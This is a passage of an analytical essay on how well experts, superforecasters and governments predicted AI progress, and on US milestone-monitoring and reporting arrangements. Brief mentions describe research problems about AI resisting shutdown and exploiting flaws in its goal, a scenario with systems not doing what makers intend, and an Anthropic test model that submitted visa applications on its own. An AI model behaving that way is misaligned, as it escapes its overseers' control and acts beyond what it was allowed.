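A fair comparison needs forecasts from people who had no more information than the White House did. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) provide the best set in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, a few months before the first White House reports, they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, with a random group of at least 24 people answering for each task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

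The second column below gives the date by which the researchers, taken together, saw an even chance.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened | Compared with the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals in July 2019 | About half a year sooner |
| Write simple programs in Python | Mid-2024 | Coding assistants could do this in 2021 | About 3 years sooner |
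| Write a history essay that would get high marks at school | Early 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in March 2023 | About 3 years sooner |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots folded clothes in 2024, but slowly | Later, by more than 2 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2050 | In November 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best person scored 90 | About 24 years sooner |

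The researchers were further off on research mathematics. They estimated that AI would be able to routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which theorems to prove, by about 2059. By summer 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in a couple of months, with proofs that passed formal checkers. People still chose many of the problems, so AI may not yet be able to do the whole task, but it will be able to before 2059.

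Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks as of February 2023 and reached a more favorable result for the researchers. He counted ten tasks as achieved, while the forecasts implied about nine. Writing and programming had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

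I would not call 0.21 a good score, though. Somebody who knew nothing about the individual tasks but gave each a 31 percent chance (10 out of 32) would also have scored 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21. Nobody could have known that rate in 2016, and Levermore rounded the probabilities down, which made the researchers look somewhat worse than they were. Still, they were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones.

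The survey also bears on the White House letter that called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45. A straight line between those two points gives

10 + 40 × (20 − 9)/(45 − 9) ≈ 22 percent

for the 20 years in the letter. When they asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the answer was 10 percent within 20 years. These figures are much closer to "very unlikely" than those in the older survey the White House cited, so Holdren and Smith were less out of line with researchers than that survey suggests. The match is not perfect, because the letter was about intelligence alone and a machine could meet that standard sooner.

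Researchers' forecasts also differed greatly by where they had studied. Those with a first degree from China gave a median of 28 years, and those with one from the United States gave a median of 76. A White House that mostly consulted Americans was therefore likely to hear late dates.

The researchers were less dismissive of long-term danger than the White House was. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 48 percent wanted society to prioritize safety research more, and 12 percent wanted it prioritized less.

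### A Stanford panel and the public

In September 2016 a panel of 17 specialists convened by Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report on how AI might change a typical North American city. The panel expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon and found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It noted that language research was moving towards systems that could hold a conversation. But it divided its forecasts into eight areas of life, starting with transport and home robots, and included no chapter on a system that might be useful in all eight. Government ministries organised their plans in much the same way.

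The public was no more specific about dates. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains responses from companies, professional bodies and individuals. None of the first 17 gives a year by which AI would have a particular ability. Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind warned that driverless vehicles would affect 3.5 million American truckers and more than 5 million people in related jobs, which has barely begun to happen. He also expected wealth and power to shift towards those best able to collect and use data, a concern that the White House survey left out.

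On safety, some of the outside advice was excellent. In the extracts that MIRI published, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research problems:

- how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work;
- how to stop it from resisting being switched off;
- how to prevent it from exploiting flaws in its goal;
- how to infer what people want from their behaviour.

Developers are still working on all four. But MIRI chose its extracts for their discussion of safety, so the extracts make the respondents look more far-sighted than they were. The respondents who described a route to general AI also mostly predicted the wrong one. GoodAI, a research company, planned to teach a system small skills in a graded order. Manuel Beltran of Boeing expected progress in brain science to lead to software copies of whole brains. Neither mentioned training a network on ordinary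 text.

### Other official foresight

Governments also had foresight staff who did not write AI strategies. The US National Intelligence Council publishes *Global Trends*, a long-range study, every four years for the incoming administration. It consulted about 2,500 people around the world for the January 2017 edition. The council's main worry about AI was that automation might change industries faster than economies could adjust, which was also the theme of the White House's economic report a month earlier. The study is better remembered for a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 cuts global travel. The scenario was useful, but the council presented it as one possible future and gave it no probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated for it.

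Japan has the longest forecasting record. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. In Japan's version, they estimate when each of hundreds of possible developments will happen. The 2015 edition, the last before Japan's AI strategy, covered 932 developments.

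When Japanese researchers checked the first Delphi survey about 20 years later, roughly two thirds of the developments it forecast had come about at least in part, but fewer than a third had come about fully. The share that came about fully is the one to compare with the 35 percent that Mullins found for other long-range forecasts, and it is no better. One advantage of the Delphi surveys over the national strategies is that someone goes back and checks them.

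### Do trained forecasters do better?

Superforecasters are people who ranked near the top of earlier forecasting contests, usually on politics and economics. If they had predicted AI well, governments could be blamed for not consulting them.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to predict scores on several AI tests a year later. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected the best model to get about 13 percent right, but it got 50 percent. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasts were again too low in a follow-up contest for 2023.

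In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which it recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four months they made forecasts alone and in teams, tried to persuade each other, and revised their answers. They finished on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

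| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad result was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. On that one question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both far worse than a guess of 50% would have scored. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems had perfect scores of 42 out of 42 a year after the 2025 result.

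The experts did better on these four questions, but very few of them worked on AI, and only five answered a related question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the opposite pattern, with experts less accurate than forecasters. The contests used different questions and experts, so I would not draw a general conclusion about which group to trust.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or even a rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped considerably, but even that did not beat the trend. (Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, which favours simple rules.)

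The forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated green technology in the same tournament, so they were not just cautious about technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Newer results

One-year forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Many worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

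| Measure at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
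| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on mathematics and software, too low on security and far too low on revenue. Their revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. So a group unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

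The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of both forecasts.

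The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for general AI in non-physical work, if it comes this century, and the superforecasters gave 2047. Those dates are later than many other forecasts from 2026. Most of the progress that the panel expected on software tasks in the rest of 2026 had happened by early May. But even a clear miss on the forecast for the end of 2026 would be weak evidence against the 2050 date, because the institute's 2022 tournament found no consistent link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk.

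### Which mistakes were peculiar to governments

Almost everyone failed to foresee how soon language models would arrive and how many tasks they would do. AI researchers and Stanford's panel made this mistake in 2016, as did the more than fifty academics who wrote the 2019 paper that Crick looks back on. Superforecasters made it again in 2022, two years after GPT-3's release. Forecasters also failed to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. It would be unreasonable to expect a ministry to have done better.

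Britain's date of 2021 for driverless cars matched Ford's. In August 2016 the company had announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride services by then, but it stopped funding its self-driving company in 2022. The researchers in the 2016 survey were more cautious, giving an even chance that AI would drive a truck better than a person by about 2027. Their forecasts were published six months before the Budget, but British ministers chose the carmakers' schedule.

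Governments were more clearly responsible for three mistakes. The White House summarised a wide spread of expert dates as "at least decades", even though the researchers had given probabilities. It also described government as the main funder of long-term research, although Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center had pointed it to OpenAI as an example of private companies thinking ahead. Third, governments were slow to revise their plans when the evidence changed. Researchers were slow too. According to Sarma and colleagues, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, but only between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

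### Would somebody always have been right?

There is a good objection to blaming governments for ignoring people who turned out to be right. With enough people making predictions, some will be right by luck. Suppose each of the 161 respondents to the White House had only a 2 percent chance of describing the next ten years correctly. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98¹⁶¹ ≈ 96 percent

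Finding a correct respondent in 2026 therefore shows very little, and an official in 2016 could not have known which one to believe.

Even the best-informed outsiders had ordinary records when their forecasts were scored. Brundage, who led the Malicious Use report, published probabilistic forecasts about AI for 2017 and later graded them himself. He gave a 70 percent chance to impressive results in transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned from one task on another, and marked that forecast false. Six of his forecasts, including that one, have an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent every time. One of the six, which he called a "freebie", was that human-level AI would not arrive that year. Without it, the average worsens to 0.29.

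I think the objection succeeds against arguments like "Legg said so in 2011" or "Hibbard warned them", but it is much weaker against measurements and working systems. OpenAI's analysis gave its estimates and method, so an official who read it did not have to trust anyone's intuition. Officials also did not need a theory of intelligence to see that one network, BERT, had set records on eleven different language tests. The charge therefore applies only to the five core documents published from November 2018 onwards. Germany published only weeks after BERT and had little more than OpenAI's figures to rely on.

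## The American plan to watch for milestones

The American update of 2019 is one of the five documents that came out late enough to be faulted. It is a special case because the White House had already planned in October 2016 to watch for this kind of evidence.

The National Science and Technology Council proposed monitoring progress in AI because it distrusted long-range forecasts, saying that those looking more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than coin flips. It suggested surveying experts often enough to detect changes in opinion, running prediction markets in which people bet on outcomes, and analysing trends in publications and patents. It thought identifying milestones would be especially valuable, meaning achievements named in advance as signs that a large leap in AI was near.

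### Three kinds of warning sign

At workshops and meetings in 2016, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI might be approaching. The researchers tended to give three kinds of answer:

- **Broader tasks.** Narrow systems would gradually widen until a single one could do many loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
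- **One method for many uses.** AI relied on separate methods for separate applications, so the thing to watch for was a single method that took over work which had needed several.
- **Specific technical advances.** The researchers most often named transfer learning. With it, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

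The council presented these as competing views of how to reach general AI. Large networks trained on broad collections of data produced all three signs within about four years.

| Sign | First system that plausibly showed it | Date | Strictest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer learning | OpenAI's first GPT | June 2018 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Broader, less structured tasks | GPT-3 | May 2020 | Not met by December 2026 |
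| One method for many uses | Google's transformer for images | October 2020 | DeepMind's Gato, May 2022 |

Transfer learning is the hardest milestone to assign a date to because, loosely defined, it existed before the report. Researchers had been reusing image-recognition networks on new kinds of pictures since about 2014. About five weeks after the report, Google researchers described a system that could translate between Japanese and Korean after training only on translations between each of them and English. That result satisfies the first half of the council's example.

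GPT is a better choice because it transferred what it had learned to different kinds of task. OpenAI trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, and with a little extra training for each test, it set records on nine of twelve, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brundage's failed forecast about transfer learning in 2017 also supports a date after that year. If the milestone had to include Russian poetry, the date would be later still, with the arrival of ChatGPT.

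GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. It was not "as capable as a person" at most of what it did, so a reader who cares mainly about that standard could choose GPT-4, which passed a wide range of school and professional exams in March 2023. GPT-3 also could not clean a house, but the robot is a poor test. The sign was about how broad and how loosely defined the tasks were, and housecleaning also requires dexterity, which has turned out to be a separate problem. A warning that depended on the robot would come too late to be useful, because it would still not have been given in December 2026, after AI has settled famous problems in mathematics.

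In October 2020, when the best image systems were still mostly convolutional networks, Google researchers cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. With enough training data, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. A stricter reading of the milestone might require one method to cover action as well as perception and language. DeepMind's Gato did that in 2022. It was a single network that played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, though it did many of these things badly.

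I chose all of these systems in hindsight, and an official in 2018 could reasonably have thought GPT a minor result. Even so, GPT came more than four years before ChatGPT, and GPT-3 came thirty months before it. The three milestones were good signs of a large leap in what AI could do. It is too early to judge whether they were also signs of general AI.

### Recommendations 10 to 12

The council turned the idea into three recommendations.

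Under Recommendation 10, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which had written the survey, should monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, "especially with regard to milestones". It should also revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and consider reporting to the public. Under Recommendation 11, the government should watch the state of AI in other countries. Under Recommendation 12, companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including how likely they were to reach milestones soon.

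The plan sensibly named a body to watch for milestones and took into account that companies would know of them first. But it set no interval for the reports, assigned no agency to watch other countries and did not require companies to disclose anything. It also left out what senior officials should do when a milestone was reached.

### What happened after January 2017

The subcommittee's charter ran only from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by Garris, one of its chairs. That left it less than ten months after the report to establish regular monitoring, and a new president was in office for six of them. One of its seven functions was to report to officials on AI in government and industry. Garris also listed the failure of knowledge to transfer between tasks as a mark of "today's AI", so at least one chair knew what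 to look for.

A limited search found no milestone report by the subcommittee. That is only moderate evidence that the subcommittee wrote none, because Recommendation 10 did not require it to publish anything.

The White House announced a new Select Committee on AI in May 2018. The committee first met that June, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT. At that meeting, it made the subcommittee its "operations and implementation arm", according to Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018). NITRD called the subcommittee "recently reconstituted", which suggests that it had lapsed or changed in the meantime.

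The National Science and Technology Council's charter gave the select committee five functions: coordinating research, setting priorities, encouraging partnerships, improving access to government data and computing, and clearing documents. Following the progress of AI was not among them, although the committee had members who could have recognised a milestone, including the heads of DARPA and IARPA.

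The National Science and Technology Council's *2018.11.30 AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018) describes a discussion of how to track agencies' work on the research plan, rather than milestones in AI. The council's 2019 update of that plan lists the subcommittee's duties as carrying out tasks for the select committee, maintaining the plan and dealing with policy issues such as testing and standards. The list no longer included watching for milestones. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* was public, but it covered the progress of federal research programmes.

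One of the signals does appear in the 2019 update, where a footnote cites OpenAI's analysis of training compute. But the council used the analysis to support a sentence about investing in data, software, hardware and security. The update was meant to cover only research priorities, so a warning to policymakers would have been out of place there, but no other document was the obvious place for one.

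Congress came closer to carrying out Recommendation 11. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose task included studying foreign competition. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. It closed that October. A law passed around the time of the report set up a permanent committee to advise the president on many topics, including progress towards general AI. The committee got its first members in April 2022 and published its first annual report in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. The White House updated the research plan again that month, adding a priority on international collaboration.

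### Compulsory reports, briefly

Recommendation 12 gained legal force on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, their measures to protect its weights, and its safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described the start of this reporting in January 2024.

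The threshold was about 300 times the amount GPT-3 had used, and by outside estimates no model released before 2025 had exceeded it. The duty to report plans mattered more, because officials would have learned about a large model before anyone trained it.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Some voluntary arrangements remained. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST, the standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to publish results. In autumn 2025 NIST also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is roughly what Recommendation 11 had asked for nine years earlier.

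### The arrangements of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It calls for a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

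Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished more than five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

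In October Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter that month (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it will also commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues.

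This is the closest thing to Recommendation 10 in ten years, because someone is again supposed to report to the top of the government. But the planned warnings are mostly about incidents, such as the task force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Incident reports describe things that went wrong, and a model can pass a milestone without anything going wrong. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to what the council wanted. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

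### Did competition make laboratories secretive?

In 2016 most basic AI research came from academics and from company laboratories that regularly published their findings. The National Science and Technology Council warned that if competition made those laboratories more secretive, monitoring might become harder and public concern might grow.

The first part was right. OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, citing both the "competitive landscape" and safety. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some of its generative AI papers by six months. Stanford researchers score leading AI companies out of 100 for openness, and the average fell from about 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though they changed some of the criteria and companies in between.

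The council deserves credit, because OpenAI was promising openness when the council wrote. Ilya Sutskever had told his fellow founders in a private email in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but OpenAI did not release the email until 2024.

Monitoring did become harder, mainly because companies have models that outsiders cannot test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before the public saw it. In 2026, METR had access to internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. A government that relies on published papers would miss almost all of this information.

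The public also became more concerned about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Secrecy is probably not the main cause, since the sharpest rise followed the release of ChatGPT, when far more people could see what AI did. The warning was right overall, though there is some doubt that secrecy added to public concern.

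The government missed the three signs even though OpenAI and Google described GPT, BERT, GPT-3 and the image transformer in papers that anyone could read. Monitoring was easiest between 2018 and 2020, but no part of the government seems to have had the job of doing it then.

### Signs, watching and decisions

The plan could have failed in its choice of signs, in the watching, or in the step from a sign to a decision.

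The signs pointed in the right direction but were too vague. How much a sign should change somebody's mind depends on how much likelier it is when a leap is near:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if a leap is near) ÷ (chance of the sign if it is not)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a leap is near. "Progress in transfer learning" is so vague that somebody might announce it 80 percent of the time when a leap is near and 60 percent of the time when it isn't. Seeing it would raise the official's estimate only to about 13 percent. A more specific sign, such as one network setting records on ten different language tests, might appear 60 percent of the time when a leap is near and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. Seeing that would raise the estimate to 40 percent. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why each milestone needs a test and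 a passing score. The council had expected the subcommittee to refine the list, so this weakness was fixable.

The monitoring failed more clearly. A body chartered for fifteen months could not follow a technology for ten years, and the bodies that replaced it mostly coordinated research. Intelligence agencies may have kept watch in secret, but if so, their work had no visible effect on the 2019 update.

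But the most serious fault was probably that the monitoring was not tied to any decision, which also helps explain why it stopped. If the subcommittee had reported in late 2020 that all three signs had appeared, officials could have read the report and done nothing, because no budget, rule or plan depended on the answer. For the same reason, nobody had much cause to complain when no report came.

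| Arrangement | What it was meant to pick up | What a warning would set off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subcommittee, 2016 | Milestones | Nothing specified |
| Select Committee, 2018 | Research priorities and gaps | Changes to research plans |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Very large training runs and safety test results | Nothing specified |
| Trump's order, 2026 | Advanced cyber abilities | An invitation to give the government early access |
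| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Not settled |

Biden's order fixed the monitoring by requiring companies to hand over test results, but it did not say what the government would do about a bad result. While the order was in force, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI. They wanted plans for specific emergencies, with "triggers" agreed in advance.

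A government can act on a sign without a plan, and the administration has done so at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That case also supports deciding earlier, because people were already using the model and officials could only leave it available or withdraw it. The signs of 2018 to 2020 would have given them years to hire experts, buy computing power and write rules.

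## How a government can forecast AI better

Agreeing on triggers in advance is one of several remedies for the faults in the first strategies. Most of them are older than the strategies, and some have better evidence than others. For example, randomised experiments support training people to forecast in numbers, but the main evidence for scenarios is reports that officials use them.

### Numbers, dates and rules

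A forecast about AI needs a numerical probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Almost every claim in the strategies lacked the last two. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for a number with an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff whether an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs could work. They put the chance of success at about 30 percent but told him that the plan had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

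The best test of this remedy ran from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Mellers and Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia. The project trained some of its volunteers, put them in teams, moved the top 2 percent (the "superforecasters") into teams of their own, and combined everyone's answers with a formula.

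The formula first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). It then takes the geometric mean of the odds *o* from *n* people and raises it to a power *a*:

combined odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(*a*/*n*)

If three people forecast 70, 75 and 80 percent, their odds are 2.33, 3 and 4, and the geometric mean of those odds is 3.04, or 75 percent. With an exponent *a* of 2, the combined odds become 9.2, or 90 percent. The extra confidence makes sense if each person has different evidence pointing the same way. The team estimated *a* from earlier results and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

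According to Mellers and colleagues, this method was up to 60 percent more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a control group. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that in the second year, the best forecaster scored 0.14 on the tournament's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Random guessing would have scored 0.53.

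The team randomly assigned some people to a training course of less than an hour on probabilistic reasoning, and they scored 6 to 12 percent better than the rest, depending on the year. The most useful lesson seems to have been to start from how often similar things have happened before. When the researchers rounded superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10 percent, the scores got worse, which is a reason to prefer "12 percent" to "very unlikely".

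These results are a weak guide to AI in the 2030s. The winners wrote most of the accounts of their success, and no season of the tournament lasted a full year, so nearly all the questions were about the near future. Superforecasters were also badly wrong about AI in the 2022 tournament, though anyone can check how wrong because they gave numerical forecasts.

### What became of the official platforms

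American intelligence agencies paid for these methods and then barely used them. In Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, the main case is a prediction market that opened on the agencies' classified network in 2010. Analysts traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and the price served as the probability. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the agencies' traditional reports. (The Good Judgment Project's best methods did better still, by about 35 percent on 139 questions.)

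One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought running a mature system was outside a research agency's job. The funding expired in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the forecasting platforms failed. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as experts who feared losing status, 56 percent to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Only 8 percent blamed difficulty of use. The sample was small, and co-author Friedman had worked with the Good Judgment team. But the interviewees knew and mostly liked the platforms, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

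A public forecasting platform lasted longer. It began as Foretell at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and then moved to RAND (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). In May 2025 RAND still wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since closed. RAND keeps a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, with 298 scored questions.

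Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The office of the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran the platform. A year later, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Forecasters could use only public information. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* lists joint questions on AI that closed in January 2024. That August, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar continues or how accurate it was.

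### Publishing the disagreement

The White House summarized forecasts for general AI that ranged from 2030 to "centuries" away as a consensus of "at least decades". It could have published the range by adding one sentence.

People disagree about AI even when they share definitions. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They want to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, because only disagreement about facts is likely to shrink as more data arrive.

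An average can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose half the experts put the chance of general AI within ten years at 5 percent and the other half at 45 percent. A minister who hears only the average, 25 percent, could wrongly conclude that each expert is moderately worried. Seeing both estimates would let the minister ask what result in the next year would surprise one of the groups.

Governments could model AI forecasting on economic forecasting. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the government's official economic forecasts and checks them in public every year. No government has an equivalent for AI. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares its forecasts from July 2020, March 2023 and March 2024 with what happened in 2024–25. Unexpected shocks, especially the energy shock of 2022, explain a large part of the errors, and the OBR describes its central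 forecasts as the middle of a range. Years of checking forecasts have not made shocks predictable, but they have shown how large the errors usually are.

Publishing a wide range of forecasts is of little use if officials plan only for the middle of it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. The two-year limit would exclude general AI in 2030 even if every expert expected it.

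### Scenarios for more than one future

A government can also prepare well for the wrong version of an event. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19.

Scenarios are meant to prevent this. A scenario is a detailed, consistent story about one possible future, and planners write several that differ in important ways. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) has five, from "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to "AI Disappoints". The office began with five uncertainties, including how capable and how safe AI would be, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the self-contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

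The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced that set in June 2026. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most mental tasks, but only "Augmented Growth" has plenty of new jobs. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and some systems no longer do what their makers intend.

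Bengio and colleagues drew on OECD scenarios for the same period in their review. They think it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The British scenarios cover the same three possibilities, so the most important question in both sets is how fast AI will progress.

Nobody can score such scenarios for accuracy. The British office deliberately gives no likelihoods to compare with the outcome. Adding them would not be enough, because the real future may mix elements of several scenarios and the probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. A set that includes slow, steady and explosive progress is also almost certain to cover the actual speed of progress.

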